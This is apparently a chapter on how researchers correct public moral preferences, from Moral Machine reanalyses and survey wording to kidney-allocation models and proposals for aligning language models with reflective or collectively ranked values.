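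Deliberative polls could also test the statistical models. A researcher could use the first survey to predict how participants would answer if they knew the facts in the briefing, and register that prediction before the discussions begin. In the invented example, the model predicts 45 percent. If the attendees were representative and learned the facts but still ended at 49 percent, the researcher would have reason to suspect that some of the apparent effect of knowledge came from a characteristic the survey had not measured.

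## Reanalysis of the Moral Machine experiment

Researchers have rarely applied several kinds of correction to the same moral question, so it is hard to tell whether different corrections lead to the same answer. The Moral Machine experiment is an exception, because other teams have put its questions to more representative samples, added response options the game lacked, and tested the preferences it recorded against moral theories.

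### Forty million choices

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people made in a game between June 2016 and December 2017. Each session showed 13 crashes. In each crash, a self-driving car with failed brakes would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the player clicked on the outcome they preferred. The groups had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

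Twelve of the 13 crashes tested six contrasts, two for each: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, fit or large, high or low status, and women or men. The software also varied at random which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. That makes nine features in all. For each one, the researchers calculated a difference between two probabilities, for example

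effect of age = P(young group spared) − P(old group spared)

This came to 0.49. Every age scenario set a younger group against an older one, and exactly one group survived, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Players therefore spared the younger group in (1 + 0.49) / 2, or about 75 percent, of their choices. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects, and the last column below converts them in the same way.

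| Preference | Effect | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 68% |
| High over low status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

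Random clicking can't explain this ranking. The researchers screened the main data only for slow responses, dropping the 33,838 that took more than 30 minutes, so many careless clicks probably remain. But if a share c of the choices is random, every effect shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size, and the order of the nine effects stays the same. If a fifth of the choices were random, for example, the true effect of age would be 0.61 instead of the measured 0.49.

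The ranking does depend on which groups the designers paired. The main results include no crash in which a car must choose between two groups of men or two groups of children. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such pairs equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and sex, because those features can't influence a choice between groups that share them. The effect of age would fall to about 0.25 and that of species to 0.29, both below the preference for people who cross legally. Awad and colleagues call the preferences for humans, for more lives and for the young "building blocks" for discussions of machine ethics, but with this change only the preference for more lives would be sure to stay in the top two.

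They also warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what society wants. Noothigattu and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, nevertheless used the game's data to build a decision-making system, described in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). For each dilemma, a voting rule combines individual preferences about the options into a collective decision, as *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) explains. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the team proposed the system as a way to automate ethical decisions even without "ground-truth principles."

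A system like this inherits the players' preferences. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transportation researcher Noah Goodall objects that some of the answers are unethical, such as putting dogs ahead of criminals. The system also depends on which questions the designers chose. The game never asked players to choose between people of different races, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving race out was itself an ethical decision. The omission kept one likely prejudice out of the data, so a voting system built on the game doesn't exactly reproduce public opinion.

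### Correcting the sample

The players were volunteers. Among those who gave their demographic details, only 27 percent were women, and most were in their 20s or 30s and had gone to college. *Post-stratification* corrects this imbalance by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. If women make up 27 percent of a sample and half of the population, each woman's answers get a weight of 50/27, or about 1.85, and each man's answers get a weight of 50/73, or about 0.68.

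Awad and colleagues reweighted the US players in this way to match the population in sex, age, income and education. All the effects kept their direction and order except the preference for pedestrians over passengers, the second smallest of the nine. This is unsurprising, because every group the researchers compared, including men and women, the old and the young, and the religious and the nonreligious, leaned the same way on all nine features. A weighted average of positive numbers is positive, so no reweighting by these characteristics could have reversed a preference.

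Savulescu and colleagues conclude that the nine preferences are probably genuine and global, partly because the dataset is so large. A large dataset lets researchers compare small groups, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical. A retired woman who seeks out a game about fatal crashes may differ from other retired women in ways that nobody recorded. The surveys by Bigman and Gray provide better evidence, because their main study used samples from the United States and the United Kingdom that roughly matched each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. When respondents had to choose between two groups, their preferences were mostly in the same direction as those of the game's players.

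Correcting the sample worldwide could change the results more, especially for age. One country supplied nearly a fifth of the players, while others supplied barely a hundred people each. When Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their preferences, the cluster they call Eastern favored the young much less than the other clusters did. That cluster includes Indonesia and Pakistan, two of the world's most populous countries, so weighting countries by population would probably reduce the effect of age.

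Even a perfect sample would preserve any bias the population shares. Players in countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters, and Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may have shaped this preference. Sampling more people from those countries would measure the preference more accurately but would not remove the influence of inequality on it.

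### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray thought the game's main defect was that it required players to favor someone. In their first study, they gave some participants two options for programming self-driving cars, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. They gave the others a third option, to treat men and women equally. Of the participants with two options, 87.7 percent chose to save women, but 97.9 percent of those with three chose equal treatment.

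The third option changed the answers on other features too. Paulo and colleagues report from the supplementary tables that 96.1 percent chose to save children over elderly people when they had to favor one group, but 77.3 percent chose equal treatment when they could. Support for saving more lives fell from 99.6 to 60 percent. It would be strange if the other 40 percent didn't care how many people die. Some of them may have wanted each person to count equally, which is also the usual reason for saving the larger group.

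The forced choices in this study were much more lopsided than those in the game, where players spared women only about 56 percent of the time. This makes sense because Bigman and Gray asked about one feature at a time. A participant who barely cared about sex had no other feature to consider, whereas a player could decide based on the traffic light or who was in the car's path. The 87.7 percent figure therefore includes many people who would use sex only to break a tie.

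The game's averages also don't show how many players ignored a feature altogether. An effect of 0.12 could mean that 12 percent of players always spared the women and the other 88 percent ignored sex, or that every player slightly preferred to spare women. Under the first interpretation, the game and the survey nearly agree about sex. The same interpretation of the age effect would mean that 49 percent of players always spared the young and 51 percent ignored age, a much more even split.

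### The dispute over wording

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who designed the game, conceded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that players could not state a preference for equality. But they pointed out that a player who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, and that if everyone had done so, the effect of age would have been zero.

They also objected to the wording of the third option. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third mentioned only treating lives equally, so it sounded as though nobody would die. Fewer people would presumably choose the same policy if it were described as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people." Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 people, the third option was to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether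 the person was a man or a woman.

Two versions of the reply describe the effect of this change differently. In the version printed with Bigman and Gray's article, equal-treatment answers to half of the questions fell "by 16 percentage points to 27%." In the manuscript, they fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. The supplementary figures that Paulo and colleagues reproduce fit the manuscript. Equal treatment fell from 77.3 to 61.1 percent for age, a drop of 16.2 points, and from 39.7 to 17.9 percent for the number of lives, a drop of 21.8 points. Neither figure ended at 27 percent. (The second supplementary table also has the figures for saving more and fewer lives the wrong way around, as Bigman has confirmed.)

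Wording probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the two studies recruited different people. The first used Prolific members in two countries, and the second Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. The objection does little to support the preference for women, since 92.6 percent still wanted cars to ignore sex. It matters more for age, where the majority for equal treatment became much smaller, and for the number of lives, where 81.6 percent now wanted to save more people.

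In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars they would allow on the road, and 89.9 percent rejected the one that considered personal features such as age, sex and status. But the question grouped these features together, so someone who wanted cars to favor children but not executives had to give up one of those preferences. The result is therefore weak evidence of what people think about age alone.

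### What the players said about themselves

The designers also had unpublished data from a page that players could open after judging 13 crashes. The page had nine sliders, one for each feature, which players could use to show how much each feature should matter. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a player who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle. More than 99 percent of the players who saw the page moved at least one slider, and the designers analyzed the answers of these 585,531 people.

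Players' slider answers mostly matched the game's results. They still favored humans, larger groups, the young and people who crossed legally. The game had found only weak preferences about sex, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians or passengers, and for these the most common slider position was equality. The results clearly differed only on social status. In the game, players had tended to spare executives over homeless people, but on the sliders they most often chose equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that the game choices revealed a bias that players would not want a car to act on.

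Status is therefore the best candidate for a correction that respondents themselves would accept. Some players may still have wanted cars to favor executives but been embarrassed to say so, since the sliders were openly about status. Researchers could check by showing players the conflict between their answers and asking which one they stood by.

The sliders are weaker evidence about age. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices they had just made. As Paulo and colleagues point out, players may have been reluctant to contradict those choices. For at least one feature, about two-thirds of players left the slider where it was. As a check, the designers looked only at players who had moved a given slider and found the same pattern, but those players had also started from an estimate based on forced choices. Starting every slider in a random position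 would have been a better test.

### Impartiality needs a further rule

"Treat them equally" also doesn't determine what a car should do. A car that must hit either a man or a woman could toss a coin, stay on course or alternate between men and women from one accident to the next. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people want *impartiality*, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for choosing a victim, but the car still needs a rule for choosing one.

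These rules can have very different results. Suppose a car will hit three people if it stays on course and one if it swerves. Staying on course kills all three, while a coin toss gives them the same chance of dying as the one. If a mother and child are both in the car's path, and it can save one by swerving left or the other by swerving right, staying on course kills both. A sensible program might first rule out that option and then choose between left and right at random.

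To find out which rules people accept, the researchers gave 102 participants nine dilemmas in which a car had to hit a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Each pair appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option, and participants were told who would be killed under every option. Participants chose the impartial option 76 percent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 percent when it meant choosing at random, and 61 percent when it meant alternating.

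So staying on course was the most popular rule, even though it had the smallest effect of the nine features in the game. Both results can be true if people care little about whether a car swerves but accept staying on course as a way to decide when they don't want to compare the victims. The study shows how often people chose each rule over favoritism, but it never offered the three rules side by side, so we don't know which one people would choose from a complete list.

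The more precisely researchers described equal treatment, the fewer people chose it, and the decline was much steeper for age than for sex.

| Third option | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering the feature | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated impartial rule | 89.5% | 41.2% |

In the last study, 58.8 percent preferred to save the young. With 102 participants, the margin of error is nearly 10 points, so it is just possible that a slim majority favors impartiality. The three samples also differed in ways other than the wording they saw. Still, a preference that nine in ten people express under every wording is much better evidence than one whose support ranges from 41 to 77 percent.

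The figure for status in the last study was 73.5 percent, compared with 84.7 percent when Bigman and Gray asked people whether cars should ignore it. The choice of characters may explain part of the difference. Bigman and Gray asked about status in general, while the later study set a doctor against a homeless person, and some participants may have wanted to save the doctor because doctors save other people. Researchers can't distinguish that concern for consequences from snobbery without asking participants for their reasons.

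### Harris's objection

The philosopher John Harris would discard the data rather than correct it. He calls the Moral Machine project "useless" because a majority can be wrong about ethics, just as it can be wrong about the shape of the Earth. He also complains that the players gave uninformed, unconsidered answers as if playing a computer game, whereas real public morality develops over a long time through history, art, literature and personal experience.

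Harris also objects on legal grounds. In an English case of 1884, shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive were charged with murder, although they pleaded necessity. Harris argues that if the law doesn't allow people to sacrifice an innocent person to save themselves, researchers shouldn't assume that a car may do so.

In their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues reply that the sailors acted in an emergency, while a legislature can decide years in advance how cars should behave. A legislature can also change the law, and it may consider public preferences when it does, as long as the new law respects constitutional rights. This answers the legal objection fairly well. In response to the complaint that people's answers are unconsidered, they note that the wording and order of questions influence professional philosophers too. That is a good reason not to leave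 the decision to philosophers, but it doesn't make quick answers in a game better evidence.

Harris's criticism is stronger against the voting system, which turns those clicks into decisions, than against the survey. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the game's designers, says he thought citizens should have a chance to state their preferences, especially where the experts disagreed, but that the aim was never to let a poll settle what cars ought to do. He and his colleagues included status and fitness partly to make clear that nobody should follow the results blindly.

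### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues argue that public preferences should inform how cars are programmed but not determine it. They think moral theory alone is not enough, because the main theories disagree and themselves rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers. But they also argue that some preferences, such as one for saving members of one's own ethnic group, should not influence policy however popular they are. Their method, *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*, has five steps.

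1. Collect the public's judgments, through surveys, citizens' juries or large online platforms.
2. Screen them. Researchers check that the sample represents the population, that people understood the question and had time to think, and that the answers don't change with irrelevant details of wording or order. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do.
3. Gather the relevant moral theories, principles and professional guidelines.
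4. Compare each remaining preference with each theory. A preference gains support as more theories agree with it, and loses its claim if all or most of them reject it.
5. Have policymakers, with advice from experts and members of the public, turn the results into a policy and submit it to the ordinary democratic process.

Comparing answers with behavior in the second step can make a large difference. In surveys, fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90 percent of women who receive the diagnosis do. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that such survey answers are only a limited basis for policy. Nobody can compare Moral Machine players' answers with their behavior, because the players have never programmed a real car for a fatal crash.

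Unlike the individual thinker in Rawls's reflective equilibrium, policymakers using this procedure don't revise the theories to fit the judgments, because they want a justified policy without settling which theory is right. Whether the public's answers then have any real influence is a separate problem.

### Three theories applied to the crashes

Savulescu and colleagues first accept the game's data as fairly robust. They say framing is unlikely to explain the results because players gave the same answers whether they saw only pictures or also read descriptions. That is slightly too strong, because Awad and colleagues found larger effects among players who read the descriptions, though the effects were almost always in the same order. More importantly, neither group could choose equal treatment, so comparing them can't show how the missing option affected the answers. Under a stricter screen,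 the preferences for sparing women and high-status people would have needed further study before any theory was applied.

They then consider three theories. The Kantian one holds that each person has an equal dignity that forbids sacrificing one person's rights to benefit others. They see this view in the 2017 report of a German government ethics commission on automated driving, which "strictly prohibited" any distinction between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. Utilitarianism favors whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualism, in their simplified version, favors what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

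Under all three theories, sex is not a reason to save one person over another. Being a woman doesn't generally make a person's future better or worse, and someone who didn't know whether they would be a man or a woman would want an equal chance of being saved either way. The public's preference for saving women therefore fails the test, although it appeared in nearly every country.

The theories disagree about whether to save the larger number of people. A strict egalitarian would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five. Utilitarianism favors saving the five, and so does contractualism, because that gives someone behind the veil the best chance of living. In a survey about rationing intensive care, 107 of 109 people chose to save five patients over one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin. Saving more lives therefore passes, because it has the support of two theories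 and strong public support. The German commission left open whether cars may be programmed to save more lives, but insisted that they must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk.

Utilitarianism usually favors saving the young, since they have more years ahead of them. Savulescu, in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025), gives a contractualist argument for the same conclusion, using the example of a 20-year-old with about 60 years to live and a 60-year-old with about 20. Someone equally likely to be either can expect 30 more years under a rule of saving the younger person, 10 under a rule of saving the older one, and 20 under a coin toss.

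In the intensive care survey, participants favored the patient who would live much longer, but mostly tossed a coin when the difference was small, such as 40 years versus 41. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that an age gap might count only if it is large, and they leave the details to further research and deliberation.

The agreement between utilitarianism and contractualism is weaker evidence than it seems. As in the veil-of-ignorance experiments, people who choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone will almost automatically reach the utilitarian answer, so counting the two theories separately is close to counting the same argument twice.

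The result also depends on which theories are on the list. Harris's own view of age is the "fair innings" argument, that everyone deserves an equal chance of reaching a normal lifespan, such as 70 years. Under it, the 20-year-old and the 60-year-old have equal claims, because neither has reached 70. If this argument replaced contractualism, two of the three theories would count against saving the 20-year-old first. Savulescu discusses the argument at length and favors giving priority to the young, but says he has no definitive argument for doing so.

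### Where the corrections agree

The table compares the main corrections on four features. The German rule shows what a commission decided on the basis of principles, but it is not a correction of the game's data.

| Method | Sex | Age | Status | Number of lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | Favors women slightly | Favors the young | Favors high status | Favors more lives |
| Reweighted US players | Still favors women | Still favors the young | Still favors high status | Still favors more lives |
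| Bigman and Gray, second study | 92.6% ignore it | 61.1% ignore it | 84.7% ignore it | 81.6% save more |
| Sliders | Mostly equal | Favors the young | Mostly equal | Favors more lives |
| Paulo and colleagues (2025) | 89.5% impartial | 58.8% save the young | 73.5% impartial | Not tested |
| Savulescu and colleagues | Rejected | Possibly relevant | Not assessed | Accepted |
| German commission | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited as a personal feature | Left open |

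Reweighting keeps the preference for saving women, but every other method removes it. The surveys and the moral theories both support ignoring sex, for different reasons, so a designer can ignore it without first deciding whether public opinion or moral theory has more authority. The case for ignoring status is nearly as strong, although it relies mainly on surveys and the German rule. Most methods also support saving more lives, but the German commission was undecided.

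The methods disagree about age. The sliders and the 2025 survey favor the young, Bigman and Gray's surveys favor equal treatment, and the three theories are divided. A designer who wants to correct the age preference has to choose a method, and that choice largely determines the answer. Germany settled the question by law in 2021, when it forbade self-driving cars to weigh human lives by personal characteristics. Awad and colleagues warn that governments that take this position will have to explain it to the public and should expect a backlash the first time a car kills a child in such a dilemma.

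Some of the disagreement may come from treating age as one question. The game averaged results from choices between children and adults, adults and the elderly, and children and the elderly. A better study would use a representative sample, randomly assign people to different wordings of the equal-treatment option, and vary the age gap from a few years to seventy. If most people favored a child over an 80-year-old under every wording but showed no preference when the gap was ten years, the seemingly conflicting surveys might be measuring different parts of the same view.

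## Complete correction procedures proposed for AI

Collective reflective equilibrium ends with a policy that people write and submit to a vote. Other researchers want to build a computer program that makes moral judgments itself, so they have to turn every correction into a survey question, a number or a training rule.

### Artificial improved democracy

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg offer the most detailed plan. Their suggestions for correcting ignorance and bias are part of a larger scheme they call *artificial improved democracy*, which is democratic in that it starts from surveys of the public. The scheme has six steps when applied to kidney allocation.

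1. Gather features. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Edit the list. They merge duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that ethicists have proposed but no respondent mentioned.
3. Retest it. New respondents say whether they accept the edited list. This sorts the features into relevant, irrelevant and controversial ones.
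4. Pose conflicts. Respondents choose between patients when one relevant feature favors patient A and another favors patient B. They may also flip a coin, which shows which differences they consider too small to matter.
5. Model each person. A program learns to predict a respondent's choices from some of their answers, and the researchers test it on the rest.
6. Correct each model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

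Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg infer the weights from choices because people are better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much each one matters. But the number of possible choices grows quickly with the number of features. With three features that each take two values, there are 8 kinds of patient and 28 pairs to compare. With six features there are 2,016 pairs, and with nine there are 130,816. A respondent can judge only a tiny fraction of these, so the model has to predict the rest.

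A surgeon could train such a model on a few hundred choices and consult it when called at 3 a.m. If the corrected model picked a different patient, the surgeon would have a reason to reconsider or call the ethics committee, but would still make the decision. Some warnings would be false alarms, since even uncorrected models of the same person often gave different answers in the kidney surveys by Boerstler and colleagues.

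### Measuring ignorance, confusion and bias

Researchers would measure ignorance by quizzing respondents or varying the information they receive. When new information changes a choice, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count the new choice as better only if the information is relevant and respondents see it as such. This is a useful safeguard because vivid but irrelevant details can also change people's choices.

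Researchers would measure confusion by varying how much respondents have to consider. They would show them patients who differ in three, six or nine features, or show them many patients at once. Suppose a respondent mostly ignores dependents when the patients differ in three features, but almost always favors the parent when they differ in nine. The respondent may have felt overwhelmed and relied on one simple difference. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that such confusion would be hard to distinguish from a considered view that dependents matter more in some situations than in others.

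These two measurements can also conflict, because showing a respondent nine features instead of three gives them more information but also more to be confused by. If the respondent then makes a different choice, the later answer is better by the test for ignorance but worse by the test for confusion. Researchers could check whether the respondent remembers the patients' details, since someone who does was probably not overwhelmed.

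To reduce bias, researchers would hide the features that respondents had called irrelevant, such as race, and then check whether clues like postal codes still caused bias indirectly. They would need data on race for that check, even though neither the respondents nor the final model would use it to choose a patient.

Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, would change the model to ignore any feature that respondents use but say shouldn't count. The result depends on how researchers do this. Suppose that, in one respondent's choices, being white adds 0.6 to a patient's total and district adds nothing. Patients are 80 percent white in one district and 20 percent white in another. If the researchers fit a model that includes race and then set its weight to zero, they remove the bias. If they delete race before fitting the model, the first district will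 gain a false advantage of roughly 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36, and the model will keep favoring white patients through their addresses.

When Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg published the scheme, they had surveyed people about features and begun collecting choices, but their ideas for measuring the three faults were still rough and partly untested.

### A trial with kidney exchanges

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried much of the scheme apart from the correction. A kidney exchange serves patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Two such patients may be able to swap donors, and a program searches for the best set of swaps.

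The researchers asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four features that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They sorted the answers into categories and dropped those that existing programs already used, such as medical compatibility. The last column below shows the share of mentions that were favorable.

| Feature | Should count | Should not count | Favorable |
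|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Health behavior, such as drinking | 53 | 5 | 91% |
| General health | 44 | 9 | 83% |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 | 78% |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 | 100% |

Freedman and colleagues kept only the top three because far fewer people had mentioned the others. But an open question measures what comes to mind more than what people approve of. Life expectancy and quality of life, which fall under "expected future," were as popular as age among those who mentioned them, yet didn't make the list. Age also had an advantage because the instructions gave it as an example. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge both problems but did not ask a new group to check the list before using it.

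Next, 289 people chose between eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before the diagnosis, and either was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94 percent of the comparisons. Age did not override the other traits, since the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56 percent and the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission won 44 percent.

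The program used these preferences only to break ties. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others but not both, so one of those two must go without a kidney, and the respondents' preferences determine which one. But the program always chooses a plan that allows three transplants over one that allows two. Freedman and colleagues set that rule themselves rather than deriving it from the survey.

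In simulations, the exact weights made little difference as long as the ranking of the eight patients stayed the same. Using the ranking did significantly affect patients whose combination of blood types made them hard to match. Correcting a respondent's weights would therefore matter for this program mainly if it changed the ranking. The researchers did not correct for ignorance or confusion, and they described the work as a proof of concept. They wrote that doctors, policymakers and people in kidney exchanges would have to help set the weights before anyone used the results in practice.

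### Interviews about kidney decisions

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, an overlapping team (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) then interviewed 20 Americans and asked them to explain choices like these. The participants imagined helping a hospital committee write its allocation rules. Each discussed which features should count and then judged three pairs of patients. One pair used features the participant had called relevant, and the other two came from the pairs on which Boerstler's respondents had often wavered.

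Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a weighted sum of features. One cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent would be terrible whether there was one child or two. Several considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, after the interviewer told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. Others counted only young dependents.

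Fitting a standard model can make such a rule look like an error. Suppose equal numbers of patients have zero, one and two dependents, and a participant gives a patient 1 point for having any. The best-fitting straight line gives 0.5 points per dependent. The model therefore gives the first dependent half the value the participant does, and wrongly predicts that the participant prefers a patient with two dependents to one with a single dependent. When the participant shows no such preference, a researcher looking for confusion may attribute the model's error to the participant.

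The interviews also show why a correction for ignorance has to account for people's reasons. Some participants held drinking or smoking against a patient because they expected the patient to damage the new kidney. Others blamed the patient for causing the disease. In a hypothetical group of 100 respondents, everyone gives heavy drinking a weight of −1, 60 because they worry about the new kidney and 40 because they blame the patient. If they learn that past drinkers look after a transplant as well as anyone else, the 60 should drop to zero and the 40 should stay at −1. A model that applies the average change to everyone will give all 100 respondents a weight of −0.4, which none of them holds.

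Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had called patients' working hours irrelevant, but came to see them as a sign of quality of life while comparing two patients. Six were unsure of some judgments, and several people wanted more information about the patients. Conversation therefore corrected some judgments without a statistical estimate, and participants themselves decided whether the new view was better. With 20 people and three choices each, Keswani and colleagues can show that these ways of thinking exist but not how common they are. People's stated reasons may also differ from what actually influenced them.

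Keswani and colleagues recommend using models that combine weights with individual rules, and supplementing surveys with short interviews. Most of their participants thought AI could help with allocation, but 17 of the 20 wanted it used cautiously. Most of those 17 wanted a human to make the final decision or oversee the program.

### Filtered ratings as considered judgments

People ask language models about almost anything, so developers can't list every relevant feature in advance, as they could for a kidney survey. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that these developers are already doing something like moral philosophy. Brophy says the internet text a model first learns from contains humanity's raw judgments, including their prejudices and contradictions. Developers then select better examples and collect raters' rankings, and Brophy compares this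 filtered material to considered judgments. In Brophy's view, further rounds of training bring the model's answers and the developers' principles into closer agreement, as in reflective equilibrium.

The comparison overstates the quality of the ratings. Rawls required a judge to be informed and calm, with nothing to gain. Deleting careless rankings does not establish that the remaining raters knew the relevant facts or thought about both sides. The written principles are also a problem. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a list of principles called a constitution, which Brophy treats partly as a set of moral principles and partly as background theory. But background theories are supposed to have independent support, so that they can expose mistakes in the principles. Brophy concedes that a constitution is used in training because the company that wrote it chose to use it, not because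 independent evidence supports it.

The more useful part of Brophy's paper is a proposal to let judgments about cases change the principles. Software would compare a model's answers with its constitution and flag contradictions. If a contradiction persisted, people would review the principle instead of automatically retraining the model. For example, a rule against giving medical advice might stop a chatbot from telling someone with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance. Nearly everyone would judge that the chatbot should give that advice, which would give the developers grounds to rewrite the rule.

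Brophy accepts that the designers, not the model, do the reflecting, so the designers decide what counts as an improvement. Brophy wants them to consult a wide range of people, including marginalized groups. The argument is conceptual, and Brophy did not test whether the procedure leads to better judgments.

### Reflecting with a chatbot

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) have individual users reflect on their own judgments. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched characters in a simple farming game pick apples and collect garbage, and judged whether one of them was behaving respectfully. Each participant explained a few of these judgments to a chatbot. The chatbot guessed which features the participant was using, such as whether the character stayed on its own land, and suggested others to consider.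 Participants could then revise their answers.

The system next asked about the scene it found hardest to classify, using the formula

U = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

The uncertainty was 0.9 when the two labels had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.1 when they had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Finally, a language model read the whole conversation and predicted how the participant would label new scenes.

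With the reflective dialogue, the system's predictions were 68 percent accurate, compared with 59 percent without it, on a measure where random guessing scores 50 percent. In a second study, nine people judged crashes adapted from the Moral Machine, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53 to 65 percent. However, a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's answers reached 79 percent on the crashes. A conversation seems most useful when researchers can get only a few answers from each person and people disagree a good deal, as they did about respect.

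These figures measure how well the system predicted people's views, not whether reflection had improved those views. Participants labeled the test scenes after talking to the chatbot, and several said that its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. If the chatbot suggests that collecting garbage is respectful and a participant adopts the idea, the system will predict that participant's labels more accurately, partly because it supplied the idea. Blair and colleagues could separate learning participants' views from changing them by having a random half of the participants label the scenes without the dialogue, or by giving different groups different suggestions.

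Participants decided whether their new definitions were better than their old ones, and there was no outside standard for overruling them. But the chatbot influenced which alternatives they considered. Only 7 of the 21 people in the first study, and 1 of the 9 in the second, went back to revise their answers when they had the chance.

### Voting on which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) also use a chatbot to interview people, but then ask participants to compare one another's values. They define a value as a criterion for choosing that a person cares about for its own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

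A chatbot asks people what a language model should consider when it answers a particular request, and writes each person's answer on a "values card." Participants then see two cards for the same kind of request and say which value is wiser. These comparisons form a *moral graph*, a network in which each link runs from one value to another that people consider wiser in that situation. A model could then follow the values people judged wisest for the request it receives.

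Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked near the top, although nobody had designated them as experts. A filter that excluded people with a personal stake might have removed these women.

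That is encouraging evidence that people accept the process, but weaker evidence that the winning values are wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues could follow people who later face one of these decisions and ask whether they would still choose the winning value. The researchers also left training a model on the graph for future work.

Votes on pairs of values may not produce a wisest value. Suppose a third of participants rank three values A, B, C, from wisest to least wise, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then consider A wiser than B, two-thirds B wiser than C, and two-thirds C wiser than A.

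Participants decide which values are wiser, but the researchers decide what may appear on a card, and they exclude ideological positions such as being "pro-life." For a Christian girl considering an abortion, one card concerns whether the model can encourage her to make her own choice, and another whether it can help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A model could easily do both, so the method turns a political conflict into compatible advice. But a participant who believes that abortion is the killing of a child might think neither card expresses what matters most.

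The same three researchers later helped write *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which criticizes attempts to correct people's preferences for bias or missing information. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone has to decide what counts as full information, and preferences alone can't settle it. They would instead build models that record why people value something and how their values support one another. Such models must still distinguish real values from addictions and passing fashions. The researchers hope to base that distinction on philosophical accounts of how people learn what matters, and describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

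### A floor beneath people's preferences

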